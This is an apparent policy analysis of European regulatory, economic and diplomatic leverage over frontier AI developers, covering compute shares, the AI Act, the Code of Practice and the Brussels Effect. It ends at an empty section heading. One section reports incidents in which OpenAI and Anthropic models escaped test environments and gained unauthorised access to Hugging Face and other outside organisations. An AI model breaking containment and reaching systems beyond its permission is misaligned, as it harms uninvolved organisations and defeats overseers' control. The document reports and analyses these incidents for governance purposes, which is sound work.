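# European influence over frontier AI: regulatory, economic and diplomatic options between the United States and China

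## What is Europe's position in frontier AI, and who can act for it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of developing them. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, from writing and programming to analysing images, and other firms can build it into their products. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the leading models. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai follow some months behind. Europe's main contender is Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023 by three former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta.

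European influence over frontier AI is therefore mostly the ability of European governments, institutions and firms to affect what American and Chinese developers build, how they test it and the terms on which they release it. "Europe" here means the European Union and its 27 member states, together with the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Norway. These states have no common government.

One reason to want European influence over frontier AI is catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction. For example, a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or AI systems could act against human wishes without anyone being able to stop them. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, uses the related term "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are.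 Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) judged in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* that no existing technique for understanding or containing AI systems gave sufficient assurance for more advanced models.

### Europe's share of compute and models

Developers need compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Negele and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing performance, China 14 per cent and the EU nearly 5 per cent. They caution that the dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers, captures government machines better than private ones, and leaves out other kinds of computing capacity. Since public supercomputers make up a good part of Europe's large machines, the bias towards government machines may overstate Europe's share.

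Newer estimates are similar. EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026), with data from November 2026, gives the United States 72 per cent of AI chip compute, China 9.9, the EU 5.1 and the United Kingdom 1.2. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, also assumes roughly 5 per cent for Europe, down from the 6 to 7 per cent that analysts reported for early 2025. This agreement makes the estimates somewhat more credible, though they may share underlying data, and the tracker's lower figure for China could equally reflect a different counting method or a real decline.

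World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so a region has to more than triple its capacity every year just to keep a 5 per cent share. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* that a coalition wants Europe to reach 15 per cent by 2030.

Europe's share of AI compute depends on whether data centres are counted by location or by owner. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Some of those chips may be abroad because, as Epoch AI notes, a company may build data centres outside the country where it has its headquarters. A Microsoft data centre in Germany would add to Europe's share in a count by location and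 to America's in a count by owner. Germany can regulate the building and its power supply, but Microsoft decides whose models run there.

The same split appears across the rest of the industry. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record separately where firms are headquartered and where production happens. Swiss companies have links to nine positions in the chain, while Swiss territory hosts only one. They stress that neither kind of link is enough to establish government control. Google DeepMind, for example, is based in the United Kingdom but belongs to an American company.

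The EU is a large customer for AI but a small producer, apart from some specialised suppliers such as ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the machines for printing advanced chips. According to the EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute tracker, individuals in the EU use generative AI slightly more than Americans do, and businesses adopt AI at about the American rate. The EU has 31 per cent of the American level of general data-centre capacity, compared with 7 per cent for AI chips.

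Europe's position is much the same in models as in chips. One of the 64 top large language models is European, according to Soumaya Keynes's column *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (The Straits Times, 2026). In late 2025 Negele and colleagues estimated that European models lagged the best American and Chinese ones by 6 to 12 months. They based this on comparisons by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and on the scores of Magistral Medium, then Mistral's most advanced model. Magistral Medium scored 75.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, against 85.1 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 88 for Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus.

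Mistral has since released a much stronger model, Large 4, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Mistral introduced it in October 2026 as its largest and most capable model. By the company's own figures, it scored 41 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, level with the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Anthropic's closed model Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent on the same test.

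Large 4 does less well in broader comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* page gives it a score of 26 on the firm's general index of model intelligence. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) ranks that score tenth among 23 models, behind the leading Chinese open models and the leading closed models. Earlier independent tests of the preview version ranked it the best model from outside the United States and China, according to *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026).

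Scores do not convert neatly into months, but a rough lower bound is possible. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. If that average still holds, and Large 4 sits below the best open models, Europe's overall lag is probably longer than four months, which leaves the estimate of 6 to 12 months plausible. The lag in coding may be shorter. For comparison, Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. The figure of "12 to 18 months" that also circulates, reported in Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026), is the time an EU envoy believes Europe has left, not an estimate of the present gap.

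A model half a year behind the best is good enough for many everyday purposes, but there are two arguments for worrying about the lag. First, customers heavily favour the leaders. Negele and colleagues compare OpenAI's annualised revenue of $10 billion in June 2025 with the $60 million that forecasters expected Mistral to earn in all of 2025. Second, developers increasingly use AI to do AI research, so whoever has the best model may improve fastest. This second argument is a prediction, and its strength depends on how much of the research AI can take over.

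### The RAND Europe assessment

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* is the most extensive assessment among these works of Europe's position as a whole. RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, produced the report, and RAND published it on 16 December 2025. It examines whether Europe is ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. The researchers consider it plausible that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

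Their method was a narrative literature review. Between July and November 2025 they searched academic databases and existing bibliographies, gathered about 300 articles, working papers and reports, and went on until new sources added little. They then assessed Europe on three dimensions:

- strategic awareness, or whether governments can follow and interpret progress at the frontier;
- competitive positioning and leverage, which takes in models, compute, data, capital, energy, talent and the use of AI, as well as Europe's hold over supply chains and markets;
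- the robustness of current strategies, including their funding and coordination.

The researchers conclude that Europe is not adequately prepared on any of them. EU institutions follow the frontier less well than the British government does, Europe trails on most inputs to AI development, and its strategies are scattered across Commission departments and national capitals. The researchers recommend that the President of the Commission order an "AGI Preparedness Report" within about six months, modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, and do not propose a list of policies themselves. They acknowledge the obvious objection that a year after Draghi reported, the EU had fully implemented only 43 of his 383 recommendations. They answer that mistakes on this scale would have serious consequences, that AGI would affect many policy fields at once, and that the right policy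 depends on technical details politicians do not yet have.

A narrative review can give a broad picture but is less reliable for any single figure. The researchers chose sources by judgement, kept the core review to publications in English, and stopped in November 2025, so the figures for compute shares and the model lag depend on the quality of the underlying datasets. The verdict also depends on the AGI timeline. Someone who expects AGI much later, or never, could accept every figure and still find Europe's pace tolerable. But the finding that authority in Europe is divided holds on any timeline.

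### Who decides what

The member states have given EU institutions some powers over AI and kept others. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office does this work and has a legal mandate to gather information from frontier developers and regulate them. Negele and colleagues call that mandate globally unique.

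New laws and changes to the AI Act need the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states vote. The Council decides on about 80 per cent of EU legislation, including AI regulation, by qualified majority, which normally requires at least 55 per cent of member states representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. One reluctant government therefore cannot block AI legislation on its own.

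A single government can, however, block EU decisions on foreign and security policy, the EU's finances and the harmonisation of indirect taxes, which all require unanimity. Negele and colleagues cite Hungary's veto of an €18 billion aid package for Ukraine, which forced the other states to improvise another way to fund it. They expect the same difficulty with AI wherever a plan needs common money for computing capacity or tax incentives to attract researchers. The EU can therefore regulate foreign AI developers more easily than it can raise the money to compete with them.

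Export licences are mainly the responsibility of national governments. The EU has common rules on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, but its oversight of how states apply those rules is limited. The Dutch government, not the Commission, decides whether ASML may ship a given machine to China. Common rules also do not guarantee that states apply them consistently. Negele and colleagues point to the Pegasus spyware affair, in which banned tools still received export licences.

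National security is also a member-state matter, and Article 2 of the AI Act excludes national-security uses of AI. *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) recounts how a coalition of states led by France pushed through this and several other changes during the negotiations. The AI Office therefore has no mandate to work on defence or national security. This complicates the handling of catastrophic risk, because a model that could help build a biological weapon is both a product on the EU market, which the Commission supervises, and a security threat, which 27 governments handle separately.

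The three other countries act for themselves. The United Kingdom has its own AI policy, export controls and AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, but no vote on EU law. Norway, as a member of the European Economic Area, adopts much of the EU's single-market legislation, also without a vote. Switzerland negotiates access to the single market through separate agreements. A British deal with an American developer therefore does not automatically give the EU anything, and a Commission decision under the AI Act does not bind the British government.

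### What counts as leverage

Leverage is the ability to change another party's decision because that party would lose something it cannot easily replace. An asset can be valuable, or even famous, without giving its owner any. Three conditions have to hold:

1. The asset is hard to replace.
2. Losing it costs the other side more than it costs the holder.
3. The holder can withstand retaliation.

A hypothetical example shows why all three are necessary. Suppose Arland makes a bearing for wind turbines, and its larger neighbour, Borland, gets half its electricity from turbines that need that bearing. Borland plans a dam on a river the two countries share. Arland wants its own engineers to inspect the design, and threatens to stop selling bearings to Borland until it agrees.

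If a factory in a third country can deliver the same bearing within a month, Borland changes supplier and builds the dam as planned. If a replacement would take five years, the outcome depends on how much each side would lose. Arland's threat is believable if bearings are a small share of its exports and Borland faces power cuts. But if bearings employ a third of Arland's workforce, Borland can reasonably expect Arland to back down first. Even when both of these conditions favour Arland, the threat can fail if Borland supplies all of Arland's winter gas. If Borland closes the pipeline in January and Arland has ten days of gas in storage, Arland will be selling bearings again in two weeks, and the dam will go up without an inspection. The same threat might have worked if Arland had stored enough gas for the whole winter.

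Suppose Arland divided power the way the EU does. The bearing factory is in one province, and only that province's governor can stop the shipments, but losing the gas would hurt every province. The governor has to accept a loss of trade for a benefit that all the provinces share, and the others have to trust the governor with a decision that could leave them without heating. Instead of threatening the whole country, Borland can offer the governor's province a good price for its bearings or frighten the province with the least gas.

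Negele and colleagues judge that Europe's two main assets are its place in the supply chain for advanced chips, above all through ASML, and access to the EU's single market of about 440 million consumers. No other company makes ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines. But Europe's leverage is less certain because it depends on the United States for security, energy and cloud services, and China can answer trade restrictions with its own.

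## What can the EU require of frontier AI developers by law?

The EU can set conditions for selling AI models in its market. The AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model there, including American and Chinese companies that train their models at home. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

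The Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product that runs on one. ChatGPT is a system that runs on OpenAI's GPT models. Most of the Act concerns systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The duties that matter most for catastrophic risk are those for general-purpose models, which are in a short chapter, Articles 51 to 56.

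### Which models the rules cover

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

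Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses training compute as a stand-in. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb gives the amount:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments in its training data. The factor of 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the result is:

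6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25

This is four and a half times the threshold. A model trained on the same amount of data would cross it at about 111 billion parameters.

A model's total number of parameters can overstate the computation used to train it, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. If the model above used 40 billion of its 500 billion parameters at a time, the same training run would take 3.6 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the threshold. The Commission could still decide to place such a model in the systemic-risk class. Later training stages also count towards the threshold, because the Act refers to the cumulative computation used for training.

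A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. The AI Office can therefore hear about a model before its training is finished. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept that argument.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that training a model at the compute threshold cost tens of millions of euros and that a handful of companies made such models. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more developers each year. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but it is still 10^25 floating-point operations.

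### The four duties

Article 55 gives providers of systemic-risk models four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible remedies;
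- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties do not require a developer to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and the article sets no level of risk at which a release becomes illegal. Words such as "adequate" and "state of the art" can also be interpreted in many ways. A company that ran a few weak tests and one that spent months trying to break its model could both claim to have done adversarial testing. The EU relies on the Code of Practice to make the requirements more precise.

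### The Code of Practice

The Commission published the voluntary Code on 10 July 2025, after a drafting process led by independent experts. It has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out the safety and security chapter, which only the few companies whose models carry systemic risk need. In 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described it as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models, and thought it might shape expectations elsewhere.

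A company that signs the chapter first writes a safety and security framework, a general plan for managing systemic risk. The law firm Kennedys notes that the framework should cover models still in development as well as those on the market or in use. For each model, the company then works through a sequence of steps:

1. It identifies the risks. Four are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
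2. It analyses each risk, using tests of the model and other evidence. Outside evaluators should normally take part.
3. It compares the results with criteria that it set in advance, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
4. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards or holds the model back, and then assesses the risk again.
5. It describes the results and its reasons for releasing the model in a report to the AI Office.

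The chapter also covers protecting the model's weights from theft and sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents. A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

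The main weakness is the third step, in which each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Two companies could find the same danger in their models and reach opposite decisions while both follow their own frameworks. The AI Office can question a company's criteria, but it has no common limit to compare them with. The Code is therefore better at making developers look for dangers and explain their decisions than at setting a minimum level of safety.

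The duties in Article 55 bind every provider of a systemic-risk model, whether or not it signs the Code. A signatory may use the Code to show that it meets those duties, while a provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, but signatories get no "presumption of conformity", the rule that a company following an official European standard counts as compliant unless someone proves otherwise. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms this in its preamble and describes the Code's legal effect as limited. The Commission could therefore find that a signatory had broken the Act.

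### What the Commission can do

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office turns first to technical discussions with developers and may use formal powers when these are not sufficient.

The Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. Under Article 91, it can ask for the documentation the Act requires and anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline, and a company that sends false or incomplete answers risks a fine.

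Under Article 92, the AI Office can also test a model itself when the documents are insufficient or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such an investigation by sending a formal alert. The Commission can request access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

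Article 93 gives the Commission its strongest powers. The Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk about which an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the article calls these requests, a developer that refuses one can be fined. If the developer offers its own safeguards during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

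These powers apply only to the EU market. The Commission can have a model taken off sale in the EU, but it cannot order an American company to stop training the model or selling it in the United States. A recall also does little once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep a copy. The EU can affect how a developer handles a danger inside its California laboratory only through what the developer stands to lose in Europe.

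### Would the fines deter a developer?

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider has the right to see the preliminary findings and respond, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

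OpenAI is a useful example because it is also one of the companies in the first enforcement case. Press reports put its revenue for 2025 at about $13 billion. A fine decided in 2026 could therefore reach:

0.03 × $13 billion = $390 million

If the Commission decided in 2027, it would use revenue for 2026. Each additional $10 billion of yearly revenue raises the ceiling by $300 million. Annualised revenue, which scales one recent month or quarter to a full year, would overstate the ceiling for a company growing this fast.

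The maximum fine, three per cent of a company's annual turnover, equals about eleven days of sales. OpenAI would be foolish to risk that much to avoid writing a report or answering a letter, so the fine is probably large enough to enforce the less burdensome duties. It may not be large enough to make OpenAI delay an important model. If OpenAI expected a three-month delay to cost it $1 billion in sales, and saw a one-in-four chance of the maximum fine, the expected fine would be just under $100 million, so on financial grounds alone it would release the model.

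The €15 million alternative matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, but it can be a much larger share of their turnover than bigger companies would face. For Mistral, it would be more than a quarter of the revenue forecast for 2025.

Exclusion from the EU market would cost a large developer more than a fine. A company that makes a fifth of its sales in the EU would lose more than the maximum fine after about eight weeks off the market. But European customers would lose the model too, and the American government already objects to EU digital law. The Commission would therefore probably need evidence of a serious danger before it excluded a model, which makes the threat less useful for ordinary breaches.

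### The Digital Omnibus and the AI Office's resources

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, a week before these enforcement powers began. It postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is August 2028. The amendments also ban systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, from 2 December 2026.

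The rules for frontier models barely changed. The compute threshold, the four duties, the Commission's powers over models, the maximum fine and the starting date for enforcement all stayed the same. The main change is that the Commission can no longer make codes of practice generally binding through a separate legal act. It must assess whether the codes are adequate and publish the result.

The AI Office now also has sole responsibility for most AI systems whose maker built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the Office can inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal its offices. It can also impose penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day that a company refuses to cooperate.

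Articles 91 to 93 list no such inspections for models. The Office may therefore have stronger powers to investigate ChatGPT than to investigate the model inside it. In practice, documents about a product will often describe its model. But the amendments allow the Office to use what it collects with its new powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. Its inspectors can also enter only premises in the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their research in the United States.

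The Office is small for this workload. The Commission reported in 2025 that the Office had more than 125 staff, and only some of them work on the safety of general-purpose models. The others deal with research funding, support for European companies and the rest of the Act. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources, and its preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but it does not specify a budget or a number of posts. The Office's funding still depends on the EU's ordinary budget negotiations.

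The Omnibus lets the Office recover the costs of supervising AI systems, but not models, from companies that break the rules. It can do so only after a successful case. Fines on AI systems go to the EU's general budget. The Office can hire outside experts to evaluate models, which makes its size less of an obstacle, but it still needs people who can judge the experts' work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November to back full enforcement.

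### The first enforcement test

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Developers use closed test environments partly to keep a model's dangerous actions from affecting anyone outside, but in these cases the models harmed organisations that had no part in the tests.

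The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), three weeks after it gained its new powers. That week Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests dealt with cybersecurity, safety and copyright. She did not say which companies had received them (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

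*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) gives more details from two speeches by Virkkunen. On 9 October, she told the Act's scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One of the questions was whether the companies ran their models in environments the models could not break out of. In Dublin on 14 October, she added that the requests covered outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

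On the day of the Dublin speech, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the investigation to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. Public accounts differ on whether the questions about the two incidents were part of the August requests or followed in a separate round in October.

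The next step may be a formal investigation of each company. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing the investigations and could open them that month or in January. Its unnamed sources said the Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced an investigation or accused either company of breaking the Act.

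The most likely charge is a failure to assess and reduce risk. Bloomberg's sources described the incidents as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research. The duty to provide adequate cybersecurity fits less well, because it concerns protecting the model, and in these incidents the model was the attacker. A charge of failing to report incidents would also be hard to bring against OpenAI, since Euractiv reported that the company had notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act. That notification does not settle whether the Act applies, because a careful company might report an incident even if its lawyers believed it had no duty to.

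### Does the Act cover testing inside a company?

Both breaches happened during tests, and Article 2(8) of the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before their release. Lawyers who think the Commission has overreached rely on this provision. They can also point to Recital 25, part of the Act's preamble, which applies the exclusion to commercial product development as well as academic science.

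The definition of a general-purpose model also supports them, because it leaves out models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. On this reading, an unreleased model in a test environment is not yet legally a general-purpose model, so Article 55 places no duties on its developer, even if the test goes badly.

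The opposite reading starts from Article 55, which requires providers to reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development". That word would have little purpose if the Act covered nothing before release. The duty to notify the Commission of a model that is going to cross the compute threshold also applies before release. The Commission made this argument in its 2024 guidance, long before the two incidents. Recital 97 supports the argument by stating that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". However, the same recital repeats the exception for research before release, and a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it.

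A further argument could bring the tests within the Act. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that the exemption covers only the time before a model is deployed at all, even inside the company. On this reading, the exemption would no longer apply to the model if OpenAI's or Anthropic's staff were already using it for everyday work. Apollo acknowledges some uncertainty.

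The other argument is weaker than it sounds. It relies on the fact that Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", and a model that breaks into a real company's systems is acting in the real world. But the Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape from a laboratory test is hard to fit into that definition.

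The outcome may depend on facts that the companies know better than the public. If the company had released the model before the test, the exemption does not apply, because it covers only activity before release. If the company released the model afterwards, the Commission could argue that the risk assessment for the release had to cover what happened in testing. The Commission's position is weakest for an experimental model that the company never released or used outside research. A separate exemption, for models built solely for scientific research, is unlikely to help either company if it intended to sell the model.

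For models that do reach the market, the Commission seems to have the better argument. A developer cannot properly assess its model's risks at release if everything it did before then is irrelevant. The text is still ambiguous enough for a company to challenge a fine, and the Court of Justice would make the final decision, probably years later.

If the narrow reading prevailed, developers could still be liable for the breaches under other laws, such as computer crime laws, but the AI Act's safety duties would begin only at release. A model that escaped human control during training or testing could cause a catastrophe before those duties applied. The EU would have to amend the Act to close that gap.

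## Do European rules and standards change what developers do elsewhere?

The AI Act binds developers only in the EU market, but it could also affect what they do elsewhere. A company may find it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere than to maintain a separate European version of its product, and other governments may copy the rules into their own laws. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels Effect" in a 2012 article and developed the theory in a 2020 book. The effect matters for catastrophic risk because models that nobody sells in Europe can still harm Europeans, for example by helping someone on another continent make a dangerous virus that then spreads to Europe.

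### How the Brussels Effect works

The Brussels Effect is *de facto* when companies apply EU rules outside the EU although no local law requires it, and *de jure* when other states write EU-inspired rules into their own law. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), had both effects. Companies changed products in several countries outside the EU, and in 2021 China adopted a law with similar protections against companies, though not against the state.

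Bradford's theory sets five conditions for companies to apply EU rules worldwide:

1. The EU market is too large to give up.
2. EU institutions have the expertise to write workable rules and the power to enforce them.
3. The EU's rules are stricter than those elsewhere. Otherwise, a company that follows them changes nothing abroad.
4. The target of the rules cannot move away. An investor can move money from Paris to Singapore, but a company that wants customers in Paris has to follow the rules there.
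5. The product is difficult or expensive to split by region.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to the Commission's first draft of the AI Act. In their account, a company first decides whether the EU market is still worth having under the new rules. If it stays, it decides whether to sell one version of its product or two. In simplified form, it sells the EU version everywhere when:

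cost of keeping a second version > profit lost by following EU rules elsewhere

Suppose the EU required a filter that blocks some questions about biology. The filter would annoy some customers, so running it worldwide would cost the developer $16 million a year in lost profit outside the EU. Running it only for European users would cost $2 million in extra engineering, so the developer would do that instead. Now suppose the developer could meet an EU rule only by training its model differently. Using the new model everywhere would cost $160 million in lost profit outside the EU, but training a second model would cost $500 million. The developer would therefore train one model that meets the EU rule and use it everywhere, including in the United States.

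### Do frontier models meet the conditions?

The EU market is large enough that a company selling AI services has good reason to keep access to it. A company that gives away its model's weights has less reason to do so, because it earns little directly from European users. Negele and colleagues conclude that Europe's main levers, including market access, "provide limited influence".

The EU's AI Office has legal powers over frontier developers that no other regulator has, but few staff. The EU's rules are also stricter about procedure than about results. Each signatory of the Code of Practice sets its own limit for acceptable risk, so it could comply in full and still release the same model it would have released without the Code.

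The fourth condition holds fairly well. Training a model in Texas does not exempt OpenAI from the Act, but the company can launch the model later in Europe than elsewhere if it accepts some delayed sales.

Whether companies can split a frontier model by region depends on the part of the work:

| Part of the work | Can a company treat Europe separately? | Could an EU rule change it worldwide? |
|---|---|---|
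| Training | Only by training or adapting a second model | Likely, if a rule required different training |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Hardly, because the results apply to every copy of the model | Likely |
| Protection of the weights | Hardly, because a thief can steal the same weights from any data centre that holds them | Likely |
| Filters on questions and answers | Yes, by checking the user's location | Less likely |
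| Features and release dates | Yes, by switching features on later in Europe | Unlikely |
| Documents for regulators | Yes, by writing separate ones | Unlikely |

Researchers disagree about how far European AI rules change what companies do elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) describes Christoph's (2026) argument that companies can limit compliance to Europe more easily under AI rules than under privacy rules. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that stored and processed their data, and then had no reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. An AI company, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full documentation. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models if the rules come to require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda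 (2025) argues that the rules already come close to requiring this, because the Code's safety measures apply to the model and not to each product, which makes the Code a worldwide baseline for companies that sign it.

Iradukunda's argument is convincing for testing and security, but less so for decisions about release. If tests for the EU showed that a model could help make a biological weapon, the developer would know this about every copy, but it could still keep the model out of Europe and sell it in the United States.

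### Who signed the Code?

In August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that companies would probably apply EU rules worldwide to some high-risk AI systems, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. Nobody can test that prediction yet, because the EU has postponed those rules to 2027 and 2028. They were less sure about foundation models, their term for general models on which others build products. They suggested that developers might adapt these models to make compliance easier for European customers, and noted that lawmakers might add rules for the models themselves. Lawmakers have since added such rules, and the Code is now the best place to look for an effect outside the EU.

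Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in August 2025. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said it signed that chapter because it supports AI safety (The Standard, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025).

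Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and the other major Chinese developers are also absent from the Commission's list of signatories.

The signatures show that most leading American developers would rather cooperate with the EU than leave its market, but not that these companies behave differently elsewhere. Signing also had advantages inside the EU, where signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The article also reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

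### Did developers change their safety frameworks?

Several developers had safety frameworks before the Code required them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The experts who drafted the Code produced their first version only in November 2024 and took much of its structure from these companies' existing practices, so at first the developers influenced Brussels. Meta also published a framework in February 2025, keeping a promise companies had made at a summit in Seoul, but it rejected the Code.

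Changes after July 2025 are better evidence. In September 2025, two months after the Code listed harmful manipulation as a risk, Google DeepMind added it to its own framework. The timing fits a Brussels Effect, but Google linked the change to its own research on manipulation and might have made it anyway.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its safety framework. Three months later, it announced that it would sign the EU's Code of Practice, which covers manipulation. It can meet that commitment by writing a separate document for the AI Office, without changing the framework it uses for decisions elsewhere. Anthropic did something similar in December 2025, when it published a compliance framework for California's new law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it.

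A convincing test of the Code's influence would compare what companies did before and after it on points where only the EU asks for more. For example, researchers could check whether signatories gave outside evaluators more time with models before release, and whether non-signatories did the same. A change made after the Code could also be the result of public pressure, new research or American law.

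### Products that reached Europe late

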